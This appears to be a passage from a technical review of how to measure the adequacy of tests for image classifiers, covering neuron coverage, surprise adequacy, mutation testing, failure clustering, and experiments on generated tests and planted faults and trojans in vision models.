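Neuron coverage is the share of a network's internal units, or neurons, that a test suite activates. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests execute. The tester needs the suite, access to the network's internals and a threshold $t$. If $N$ is the set of neurons and $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, scaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer, then

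$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons } n \text{ with } \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one test } x}{|N|}.$$

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. Four count as active at a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%, but only one does at a threshold of 0.75, which reduces coverage to 17%. Coverage also depends on the network. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, the same 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

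Later versions divide the activations more finely. K-multisection coverage splits the range of each neuron's outputs seen in training into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range, and top-k coverage counts neurons that are among the most active in their layer for at least one test input. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) also describes measures for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, such as whether a change of sign in one independently changes the sign of the other.

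The comparison with program code fails because neurons don't correspond to separate pieces of logic. Software testers assume that inputs covering the same code will either all fail or all pass, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain. In a network, two pictures can activate the same neurons, yet one can pass while the other fails, so activating a neuron once is weak evidence of whether the network uses it correctly.

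*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper by Li and others, concludes that earlier studies had probably credited high coverage with failures that adversarial search had found. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples occurred throughout the small regions that structural coverage criteria define, while natural images were very sparse. A tool that searched for adversarial examples would therefore find many in any of these regions.

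Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this more directly by modifying PGD and another norm-bounded attack to try to raise coverage as well, using an added term that rewards varied activations. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attack's success in only two of 64 results, and a negative one in 33. Higher coverage also went with less natural pictures in 44 of the 64. Yan, Tao and colleagues studied the effects of retraining in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that retraining on coverage-guided tests raised coverage without a matching rise in the networks' quality, and that the coverage-guided tool was less effective than PGD.

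Harel-Canada and colleagues counted successful norm-bounded attacks as defects, so their result doesn't show whether neuron coverage helps with faults such as reliance on the sky. Aghababaeyan and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they used natural pictures and counted groups of failures. They drew 60 random subsets of the test pictures at each of five sizes and compared coverage with the number of groups revealed. For one CIFAR-10 network, the correlation with neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.22 and was never statistically significant. Some of the finer measures correlated significantly at certain sizes, but not consistently across sizes and networks.

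A more recent measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses the variance and covariance of neuron activations instead of thresholds. Kim and colleagues show that it loses basic properties of a coverage measure as a result. Suppose two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in one neuron, which gives a variance of 100. Adding tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite can't be worse at finding faults. To prevent such drops, NLC ignores any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first and 100 if the ±10 tests do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test pictures, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest for the same network.

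### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how much a network's response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data. The tester records the network's activations for each training input and for the test input, then computes a score from the difference. One version estimates how likely the test activations are given the training activations, while others measure the distance between them. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the underlying idea that a good test suite should be surprising compared with the training set.

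A test's surprise score has no upper limit, so to get a percentage, a tester must choose a range and divide it into buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. For example, with five equal buckets from 0 to 10, tests that score 1, 1.5, 3 and 9 fill three buckets, and coverage is 60%. If the tester extends the range to 20 and keeps the buckets the same width, coverage falls to 30% for the same tests.

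A surprise score also reduces every kind of difference to one number. Pictures of a palace at night and a palace behind scaffolding may be equally surprising and fall into the same bucket, although they could reveal different faults. Pictures that reveal the same fault can also differ in how surprising they are and fill several buckets.

Some faults may not look surprising. If a classifier responds almost entirely to the sky, a palace under cloud could produce nearly the same activations as the cloudy castles in its training data, and the network would therefore mislabel it as a castle.

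Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied surprise coverage, which divides the range of surprise scores into buckets and counts how many a test set fills. On natural images, they found little connection between this measure and the number of fault groups covered. For the likelihood-based version, the correlation on a CIFAR-10 network was between −0.05 and 0.08. Surprise scores may still help testers find images unlike the training data, but filling more buckets is weak evidence that a test set covers more faults.

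### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, the tester deliberately puts faults into copies of the system and checks whether the test suite notices. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a suite kills a mutant if its results on the mutant differ enough from its results on the original. The mutation score is

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants made}}.$$

A mutation score is closer to fault-class coverage than neuron coverage is, because it measures how many deliberate changes to the network the tests detect, and the tester knows what each change was. The score is more informative when the changes resemble real faults.

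DeepMutation, a tool from 2018, can create mutants by directly changing a trained network, for example by adding random noise to its weights or switching off some of its neurons. These mutants take little compute to create because they need no further training. But developers don't normally introduce faults like these, so a test suite that detects many of them may still miss the faults that occur in practice.

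DeepCrime instead imitates developers' mistakes. Its operators, the rules for making mutants, draw on a catalogue of real faults in these systems compiled by Humbatova and others. Kim and colleagues note that developers use the word "fault" broadly, to include both errors in a model's code and badly chosen training settings. A DeepCrime mutant might therefore be a network trained with an unsuitable learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step.

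Making such mutants requires training networks, which takes much longer than changing a few weights. Training is also partly random, so two networks trained from the same code differ slightly. To tell a mutant's effect from ordinary variation, the tester has to train several copies of each version and compare their results statistically.

Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to make 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary test set killed 44. They then made a second set by adding adversarial perturbations that didn't change any of the original network's predictions, and so caused no new failures in it. This set killed 46. They attribute this result to the perturbations moving images closer to the decision boundary, where a small change in the network is more likely to change the prediction.

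A difference of two mutants is too small to rank the sets, and more than half of the mutants survived each set. The totals don't include how many mutants both sets killed, so together the sets could have killed as few as 46 or as many as 90.

A mutation score measures how well a test suite would detect certain faults if they were present. It doesn't identify what is wrong with the network under test. A mutant trained with a bad learning rate can do worse on all sorts of pictures, so almost any large test set might detect it. Killing that mutant is no evidence that the suite would reveal a narrow fault, such as reliance on the sky. To measure that, the tester would need to make a mutant with that fault.

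### Clustering the failures

In clustering, a program represents each failing input as a list of numbers and groups the inputs whose lists are similar. The number of groups a test suite reaches estimates the number of faults it reveals.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe each misclassified image with 512 features from VGG-16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and add the correct label and the wrong label given by the network under test. They then reduce the number of dimensions and use the clustering method HDBSCAN to find regions where many failures lie close together. This produced between 85 and 187 clusters across six combinations of network and dataset.

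HDBSCAN treats isolated failures as noise rather than assigning them to a cluster. Aghababaeyan and colleagues discarded these, including 213 of the 3,009 misclassified test pictures for SVHN. Some were probably just odd pictures, but a fault that causes only one or two failures in the collection can't form a dense group, so the method tends to miss rare faults. The number of clusters depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, which the researchers chose by inspecting the results and comparing standard measures of cluster separation.

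The VGG-16 features describe how a picture looks, not how the tested network reached its answer. Two similar pictures could fail for different reasons. HUDD, a method by Fahmy and others, groups failures by heatmaps of how much each internal neuron contributed to the network's answer. The heatmaps are closer to the cause of a failure, but the tester needs access to the network's internals, and a person still has to work out what the pictures in each group have in common.

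The choice of features can also favour one measure over another. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend geometric diversity, the squared volume spanned by a test set's feature vectors, which is larger when the pictures are more varied. Its correlation with the number of fault clusters was between 0.25 and 0.39 on four networks, stronger and more consistent than that of the coverage measures. But they calculated both the diversity and the clusters from VGG-16 features, which could make the two agree. To check for a related problem, they clustered all the pictures in two test sets, including the correctly classified ones, and found no significant positive correlation between the number of these general clusters in a subset and the number of fault clusters. This makes it less likely that variety alone explains the result, but repeating the study with features from another network would be a stronger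 test.

*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) combines clustering with test generation. A variational autoencoder trained on German traffic signs generates a picture of a sign from a class label and a code of 16 numbers. Projected gradient descent searches for codes whose pictures are hard for the classifier, and HDBSCAN groups those codes. Decoding the centre of each group gives a typical example that a person can look at. For the "No Passing" sign, about 42% of 2,000 generated tests failed, and the hard cases formed only three groups.

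Speth and colleagues checked whether such a group can correspond to a known fault by giving wrong labels to training pictures with bright surroundings. In the resulting classifier, they found a cluster whose centre lay 0.41 from a reference code for bright surroundings, compared with at least 1.09 for every cluster in the normal classifier. But they had chosen a property that the autoencoder already represented, and they acknowledge that the method can't find faults that the autoencoder doesn't represent. They couldn't run the test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, because the autoencoder's pictures were too blurred.

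### Maps of interpretable features

A cluster may have no obvious meaning, so another approach is to choose meaningful features first and then see where the failures fall. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes and extends DeepHyperion, which arranges tests on a map whose axes are features people can understand. For handwritten digits, one axis might be the thickness of the strokes and another their slant. Each cell covers one combination of feature values and holds the test that makes the network fail or comes closest to doing so. The search is designed to fill as many cells as possible, so it doesn't stop at the easiest way to cause failures.

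The map shows a developer which combinations cause failures, but the number of failing cells isn't the number of faults. Suppose a map has ten levels of thickness and ten of slant, and a network misreads every thick digit. That one fault might cause failures in a whole row of ten cells. A fault that depends on something else, such as a gap in a stroke, would scatter failures across the map.

Empty cells are also hard to interpret, because they may represent combinations that no valid digit has or ones that the search failed to produce. If the search fills 30 of the 100 cells and 12 contain failures, the share of cells with failures is 12% of all cells or 40% of the filled ones.

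Experts have to choose the map's features and work out how to measure them, which is difficult for varied photographs. Zohdinasab's DeepTheia instead takes features from a neural network and uses a diffusion model to alter the pictures. In a study with human judges, pictures in the same cell of the map tended to form coherent groups. Choosing features automatically saves work but loses some of the map's main advantage, because the resulting features may have no simple names.

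Even features that people choose don't always explain a failure. Zohdinasab compared the maps with two techniques that highlight the parts of an input that influenced the answer. Human assessors completed 48 questionnaires and found none of the explanations useful in 28% of cases.

Another weakness of mapping or clustering all inputs, and not just the failures, is that a test suite can cover every region without finding the faults in it. Kim and colleagues applied one such measure to the CIFAR-10 test set and obtained 40 clusters. A suite of 40 pictures, one from each cluster, therefore achieves full coverage even if the network labels all 40 correctly.

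### The repair criterion

Software engineers can tell more directly whether two failures share a fault by checking whether one fix removes both. When a programmer corrects a faulty line and two failing tests start to pass, that line probably caused both failures. This works because the fix is small and the programmer can usually explain why it helps.

This criterion is harder to apply to a network. *RobOT*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, points out that developers patch ordinary software but retrain a network, so they can judge how useful a test is only after retraining. Retraining can adjust every weight at once, and the outcome depends on the added images, the length of training and chance.

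The number of faults counted therefore depends on the size of the fix. If a developer trains the network just long enough to memorise one failing picture, the other failures may remain, so each picture seems to have its own fault. If the developer retrains on thousands of varied pictures, most of the failures may disappear together, as if they had all shared one fault. The criterion can also group failures inconsistently. One fix might remove failures 1 and 2, and another 2 and 3, while no modest fix removes both 1 and 3.

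Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a version of this criterion to check their clusters. For each of the ten largest clusters on two CIFAR-10 networks, they retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster. They then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. The original network had misclassified all of these pictures.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
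|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

If each cluster were exactly one fault and retraining fixed it perfectly, the figures would be 100% and 0%. The large gap between the measured figures is evidence that the clusters capture something the network can learn to correct. Some of the improvement on other clusters may come from further training itself, which can change the network's answers to borderline pictures regardless of which pictures are added. Retraining without the cluster's pictures would measure this effect.

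The gap could also arise without a shared cause. The clustering used the correct and wrong labels, so a cluster might consist mostly of cats that the network classified as dogs. Adding those pictures with the label "cat" could make the network more likely to answer "cat" in general, which would correct its answers for other cats in the cluster, whatever had caused the errors. Comparing only clusters with the same pair of labels would be a stricter test. Because the experiment covered the ten largest of 187 and 177 clusters, it provides little evidence about the small ones.

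RobOT, by Wang and colleagues, prioritises tests whose loss is high or close to the highest in the norm ball, then retrains the network on them and repeats until it reaches a required robust accuracy. The gain in robust accuracy directly measures the tests' combined benefit, but it doesn't show which faults were corrected, because two suites could produce the same gain by correcting different weaknesses.

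### Coverage depends on the list

All of these measures depend on a list or set of divisions that someone chose, and a different choice can reverse a comparison between test methods. Neuron coverage depends on the chosen neurons and threshold, mutation testing on the mutants, clustering on the features and settings, and a map on its axes.

In the invented example, suite A covers three of eight classes and suite B covers five. Suppose another researcher thinks "faint pixel noise" is too broad and divides it into four classes by how fine the noise is, and suite A has failures in all four. A now covers six of 11 classes (55%) and B still covers five (45%), so A ranks first even though the failures are the same.

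A list of fault classes built from the two suites' own failures omits any class that both suites missed. Neither suite contains a failure caused by scaffolding, so that class would be left off, and the combined suites would cover seven classes out of seven. Their coverage would be 100% however many classes they had missed. It would be fairer to write the list before running either test, or at least to add failures from a separate source, such as user reports.

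Coverage also gives every class the same weight. Misreading a stop sign at night counts as much as misreading it under a purple tint that no camera produces. A tester could weight the classes by how often they occur or how much harm they cause, but would have to justify the weights too.

Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures on a variety of faults, ideally ones that developers have encountered in practice. They say most studies have relied on adversarial examples and barely looked at other kinds of fault. They also suggest building a series of test suites in which each contains the one before, so that it is clear which should score higher. They say that, as of 2026, the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults, and they regard artificial faults as a workable alternative until one exists. With artificial faults, the tester knows which faults are present,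 but these include only the ones that someone thought to plant.

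## Experiments on which faults each kind of test finds

The most direct evidence that the two kinds of test find different faults comes from experiments by Dunn and colleagues in 2021. They planted one fault in each of eight ImageNet classifiers and checked whether their generated tests revealed it. They then compared generated tests with pixel tests on networks that had no planted fault.

### Eight planted faults

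To plant a fault, the researchers chose two similar classes and an irrelevant feature, then collected several hundred ImageNet photographs whose labels followed the feature. Some of the labels were deliberately wrong. After training, they checked each classifier on two sets of held-out photographs, one that followed the biased rule and one that broke it. A classifier with the intended fault does well on the first set and badly on the second.

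They generated 200 tests per classifier by perturbing the early layers of an image generator, with half the tests starting from each class. They compared each seed with its finished test by eye. A test counted as revealing if the planted feature had noticeably changed in the direction expected from the fault. For example, when a palace became a "castle", the sky had to become cloudier.

| First class and its planted cue | Second class and its planted cue | Revealing tests, first to second | Revealing tests, second to first |
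|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, on snow | Husky, on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, clear sky | Castle, cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, switched on | Monitor, switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, sloping down | Ballpoint pen, sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, handle on the right | Cup, handle on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp, strong colours | Volcano, weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, tongue in | Golden retriever, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
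| Orange, with leaves | Lemon, without leaves | 69% | 11% |

Of the 1,600 tests, 44% revealed the planted fault. The search optimised only for the target label, so any change to the sky or the colours came from what the classifier responded to and what the generator could draw.

Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low rates. The generator may be bad at drawing the change, as it was with leaves on lemons, or the classifier may have learned some other cue that accompanies the planted one. The check on held-out photographs can't rule out the second reason, because a cue that accompanies the slope of a pen in the training pictures may also accompany it in the held-out ones.

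### Why a low rate can be enough

A tester doesn't need every test to reveal the fault. If each test reveals it with probability $r$, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tests does so is

$$1 - (1-r)^n.$$

At the lowest rate in the table, 9%, the chance that at least one of 20 tests finds the fault is $1 - 0.91^{20}$, or about 85%. With 32 tests, the chance reaches 95%. At 0.8 minutes per test, 20 tests take 16 minutes.

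The 9% is an estimate from 100 tests. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, so the chance of finding at least one failure in 20 tests could be between 58% and 97%.

Someone also has to recognise the fault. A single pen that has changed its slope is easy to overlook among 20 pairs of pictures, especially for someone who doesn't know that slope matters. If a person must see three such pictures to notice the pattern, and 9% of tests produce one, the chance of noticing it is only 27% with 20 tests but over 99% with 100. So the tests could probably reveal even the hardest of these faults, but a developer should generate 100 tests.

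### No unbiased classifier and no blind judges

The calculation assumes that a revealing test is evidence of the fault. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same change would appear in tests made for a classifier without the fault, and Dunn and colleagues didn't score any such classifier.

The early layers of the generator control features such as slope and colour, so perturbing them will sometimes change those features whatever the classifier relies on. Suppose that tests for an unbiased classifier tilted the object in the expected direction 5% of the time. Then 100 tests would produce nine or more apparent successes by chance about 6% of the time, and 20 tests would produce at least one 64% of the time.

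Rates of 67% or more are much harder to explain this way, but they still need a control. If ordinary photographs of volcanoes are greyer than those of alps, an unbiased classifier might also respond to weaker colours, and the search would exploit that. The published rates cover only the expected direction. Counting how often the feature changed in the opposite direction would have given a rough control without generating more tests.

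A related weakness is that Dunn and colleagues labelled the tests themselves, knowing which fault each classifier had. They acknowledge that the labelling is somewhat subjective, and they published the pictures so that readers can judge for themselves. This hardly matters for alps and volcanoes, where the rates would still be above 40% even if half of the positive judgements were wrong. But the result for pens turned into "screwdrivers" depends entirely on nine judgements. A computer could have measured the colours, and people who didn't know the fault could have judged the rest.

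*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) had both of the missing safeguards in its study of explanation methods, which try to show what a network's answer depends on. The researchers planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if the share was below 10% for every signal and class. Some methods wrongly indicated that normal networks relied on the planted signal. In a study with 200 people, none of the methods helped participants who hadn't been told about possible signals. These results don't apply directly to generated tests, but they make it risky to assume that someone who doesn't know the fault would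 spot it as readily as the people who planted it.

### Do existing methods really score zero?

Dunn and colleagues write that the corresponding rate for existing methods is 0%. They argue that revealing these faults requires a visible change, which is larger than a pixel test allows, but they didn't run any existing method on the eight classifiers.

The argument is convincing for most of the faults, because a perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 can't turn snow into grass or open a dog's mouth. But the scoring also nearly guarantees the result. A test counts only if a person can see the feature change, and a norm-bounded test is meant to be nearly invisible, so it would usually score zero even if the planted fault had made the classifier easier to fool.

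The colour fault is a likely exception. Suppose a muted colour has red, green and blue values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. One common measure of saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest values divided by the largest, which gives 0.20/0.60, or 33%. The ℓ∞ limit lets each value move by about 0.063, so a tester can lower red to 0.537 and raise blue to 0.463, which reduces saturation to 0.074/0.537, or 14%. A norm-bounded search could therefore remove more than half the saturation from a dull picture of an alp. The usual ℓ2 limit of 3 is much stricter here. A change of that size, spread over a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, would lower the saturation only to about 32%. Nobody ran projected gradient descent on these classifiers, so it is unknown whether it would produce greyer pictures.

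Dunn and colleagues also claim that tests applying a fixed transformation, such as artificial fog, would reveal none of the eight faults. This is harder to accept, because mirroring a picture moves a mug's handle to the other side and reverses the slope of a pen without changing the correct label. A standard colour adjustment also weakens the colours of an alp. Fixed transformations could therefore probably reveal three of the faults, including the two that the generator was worst at revealing. The generator still has the advantage that testers don't have to think of transformations such as mirroring in advance.

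Ordinary photographs can reveal all eight. The held-out pictures that broke the biased rule revealed them before any test generation began, because each classifier was supposed to get those pictures wrong. But this required someone who already knew which feature to vary.

There is also evidence that editing pixels directly can expose this kind of fault. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for pixel changes that move an image towards another class, and used them to detect spurious features in ImageNet classifiers. The method needs networks that already resist adversarial perturbations. Changes that a person can recognise are presumably larger than the usual norm limits, so this result doesn't refute the claim about norm-bounded tests. Whether a test finds the fault probably depends more on how large a change it permits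 than on whether it works in pixel space.

Different search methods can also find the same fault. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) used a diffusion model to reproduce spurious features that an earlier method had found for Granny Smith apples, white sharks and tench. The paper also reports new spurious features, such as flowers that raise a classifier's confidence in "bee" without any change to the bee.

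### Failures in a network with no planted fault

Planted faults are simpler than most real ones, so Dunn and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. They generated at least 200 failing tests for each of the same eight pairs of classes.

This time the researchers couldn't trace the failures to a simple feature such as the sky. They think the network relies mainly on features that make no sense to people. They may be right, but without knowing what caused each failure, they couldn't sort the failures into fault classes and count them. They therefore used indirect evidence to argue that these failures come from different faults than those pixel tests find.

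Across 1,000 seeds, every generated test was further from its seed than the typical ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits allow, so a norm-bounded search within those limits could not have produced any of them from the same seeds. Many of the ℓ∞ distances were close to 1, meaning that at least one colour value had changed by nearly its full range.

Norm-bounded tests may still find the underlying faults, because one fault can cause failures both inside and outside the norm ball. For example, a network that identifies lions by the texture of their fur might fail when faint noise disturbs the texture, and also when the lion turns so that less fur is visible. Both failures would come from the same fault, though at very different distances from the original image. Dunn and colleagues ran their next experiment because of this possibility.

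### The transfer test

The experiment uses adversarial training to repair the model. If generated tests and pixel tests exploit the same features, the training should help about equally with both.

Dunn and colleagues ran failing tests made for two ordinary networks, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet50, on two adversarially trained versions of ResNet50. One was trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3 and the other against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. (The earlier paper by Dunn and colleagues gives the ℓ2 limit as 0.3, but 3 seems more likely because this network is 18 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the standard ResNet50.) The table shows how many of the tests the robust networks classified correctly.

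| Tests made for | Robust network | Pixel tests | Generated tests | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | ℓ2-trained | 56% | 27% | 29 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | ℓ∞-trained | 53% | 24% | 29 |
| ResNet50 | ℓ2-trained | 36% | 25% | 11 |
| ResNet50 | ℓ∞-trained | 32% | 22% | 10 |

In all four comparisons, the robust networks failed more of the generated tests. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the generated tests must detect different kinds of fault, but several other factors could explain at least part of the difference.

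The robust networks are not very accurate even on ordinary ImageNet pictures. According to the 2020 paper by Dunn and colleagues, the ℓ2-trained network classifies 57.90% of them correctly and the ℓ∞-trained network 55.45%. On the pixel tests made for EfficientNet, the two networks scored 56% and 53%, only about two points lower, so these tests may have had almost no effect on them.

Adversarial training is one possible reason. Another is that a small perturbation tuned to one architecture often works less well on another. Separating the two would require testing an ordinary ResNet50 on the pixel tests made for EfficientNet, and the published results don't include this. The difference is only 10 or 11 points on the tests made for ResNet50, which give a fairer comparison because the source network and the robust networks share an architecture.

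Changed labels narrow the differences further. In the human checks, about 20% of generated tests no longer showed the original class. If a robust network gives the new correct label, the transfer test marks it wrong. If all of the ℓ2-trained network's answers to this 20% counted as errors, its accuracy on the remaining tests would be 27/0.8, or 34%, for the tests made for EfficientNet and 25/0.8, or 31%, for those made for ResNet50. The differences for this network would shrink from 29 and 11 points to about 22 and 5. With 200 tests of each kind, a difference of five points would be well within sampling error. Dunn and colleagues don't state how many pixel tests they used, or under which norm.

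The robust networks might also have trouble with even unperturbed generated pictures. The 2020 experiments allow a rough check, because each network had to classify a seed correctly before the search began, and the pool of seeds was nearly the same for every network. In the runs that perturbed the first six layers, EfficientNet classified 212 seeds correctly, the ordinary ResNet50 209, and the two robust networks 187 and 164. The robust networks therefore recognised somewhat fewer of the generated pictures, but the difference is too small to explain an accuracy of 24–27%. The later tests may have been harder, because they used similar classes such as "screen" and "monitor".

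Dunn and colleagues had already found that these two robust networks are more fragile to coarse changes than ordinary ones. A generated test may therefore fail on a robust network because of a weakness that adversarial training introduced, rather than the fault that made EfficientNet fail. The transfer test records only whether the answer was right. Recording how often the robust network gave the same wrong label as EfficientNet would have helped to separate these cases.

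The large difference for EfficientNet probably remains after correcting for changed labels, but the networks compared differ in architecture as well as in adversarial training. The ResNet50 comparison avoids that problem, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence. Adversarial training clearly doesn't protect a network against these generated tests. The experiment doesn't establish that the failures come from separate faults, though this is plausible.

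### Can people name the fault?

A generated test is more useful if a developer can work out from it what went wrong. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this with people who didn't know what the faults were. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50. A trojan is a fault that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when a particular trigger appears in the picture.

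| Type of trigger | Examples | Training pictures altered or relabelled, per trojan | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pasted patch | Smiley emoji, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| The style of the whole picture | Jaguar fur, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| An object already in the scene | Fork, donut | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The last type is the most realistic. The network learned to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada", much as an ordinary network might learn to associate forks with food.

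Casper and colleagues tried nine tools that synthesise pictures or patches to make a model give a chosen answer. For each trojan, they used each tool to target the planted wrong answer, generated 100 visualisations, and kept the 10 that scored best. This gave the tools a considerable advantage, because a tester who doesn't know the wrong answer would have to try many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

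They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine tools. For every trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

With the best method, people identified the right trigger 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of people did recognise it, from (0.49 − 0.125)/0.875. Showing people the output of all nine tools gave the best results overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

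Two of the strongest tools made adversarial patches with an image generator, one by perturbing its internal values and the other by retraining it. A third, SNAFUE, took such patches and looked for natural pictures that affect the network in a similar way. TABOR, which optimises the trigger directly and penalises its size, was among the weakest. Of the nine tools, TABOR most resembles a norm-bounded search, but only loosely, because it can replace a whole region of the picture. Its developers had previously had trouble with large triggers.

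None of the tools helped people identify the style trojans, even though the style triggers worked at least 82% of the time. This may be partly because the tools mostly produce patches or isolated patterns, while a style affects the whole image.

SNAFUE also found unplanted faults in an ordinary ResNet. Pasting a picture of a cat onto a photocopier could make the network classify it as a printer, and adding young children to a tandem bicycle could make the network classify it as a tricycle. The EfficientNet tests didn't provide nameable faults like these, and a norm-bounded test can't include a pasted cat because the change is far too large.

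*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that invited teams to beat the 49% record and to identify four more trojans whose triggers were secret. One entry set a new record. Of five entries, two identified all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. Identifying the secret triggers was harder than choosing from eight options, but the entrants were specialists and knew which wrong answer each trojan produced.

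Both entries that found all four faults compared the faulty network with an ordinary one, a control that the earlier planted-fault experiment lacked. One entry retrained an image generator to produce patches. The other, which generated no images, ranked words by how strongly the network's answer responded to the concepts they describe, then kept the words whose concepts affected the faulty network more than the ordinary one. Developers testing a real product seldom have a fault-free copy to compare it with.

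Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real faults, because networks learn the link between trigger and answer unusually strongly. Their study didn't include a norm-bounded attack, so we can't use it to rank the two approaches. Even when a generator targeted the wrong answer that the trojan causes, people missed the cause about half the time.

### Newer benchmarks

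No replication of the 2021 experiments appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, and no benchmark of planted faults in vision models appears to include a norm-bounded attack. Researchers have built larger collections of planted faults, but they use them for other comparisons.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these benchmarks, which contains 130 object-recognition models with 18 types of planted reliance, such as reliance on colour, background or the state of a nearby object. Each model is built from two detectors. One detects the object, such as a bird, and the other detects the planted condition, such as a beach. If the bird is there but the beach isn't, the model lowers its score. This design lets a tester set the strength of the fault exactly, but it makes the fault cleaner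 than one a network learns from biased photographs.

They tested these models with a language-guided loop run by an agent. The agent checks each conclusion on two new sets of pictures, one with the suspected feature and one without. If the model's scores for the two sets are too similar, the agent revises its conclusion and tries again. In one case, it first concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings, then found that the real cue was a child playing with the bear. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

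Li and colleagues report that the agent performed significantly better with this checking step than versions of the agent and competing methods that lacked it. This comparison is useful evidence about adaptation because all of these methods can use pictures far outside a norm ball, but they differ in how they use the model's responses. The agent also found faults in widely used models that the researchers had not planted. For example, the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

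Other recent studies plant faults by controlling the training data. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) describes a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, trained on data that linked healthy lungs with visible medical devices. The method groups the classifier's mistakes to find what they have in common, without generating new pictures. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), an irrelevant feature matches the label in 98% of the training pictures for some tasks. The networks are tested on 1,000 pictures in which the feature and the label are unrelated, so a network that relies on the feature scores badly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines methods for finding and correcting such faults when data are scarce.

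### Measured differences and inferred ones

In the experiments, generated tests lay far outside the usual norm balls, and adversarially trained networks failed more of them than of the pixel tests. Generated tests also changed several planted features more often than chance would likely explain, although the exact rates depend on judges who knew the answers.

The conclusion that norm-bounded tests would miss the planted faults is an inference. It is strong for snow, clouds and dogs' tongues, because the necessary change exceeds the norm bound, but weak for colour. The claim that the two kinds of test find different faults in ordinary networks is even less certain because it depends on the transfer test.

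All eight planted faults involve features that people can see, which favours a generator that moves objects and changes backgrounds. Nobody has tested the opposite case, such as a classifier trained to rely on a faint, fine-grained pattern added to every picture of one class. A gradient search inside a small norm ball would probably find that fault quickly, while a search restricted to the first six of a generator's 18 layers would probably never produce the pattern. A fair benchmark would plant faults of both kinds, include an unbiased network, and give both tests the same seeds and computing time. The people judging the results should not know which fault each network has.

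## Whether passing norm-bounded tests predicts other kinds of robustness

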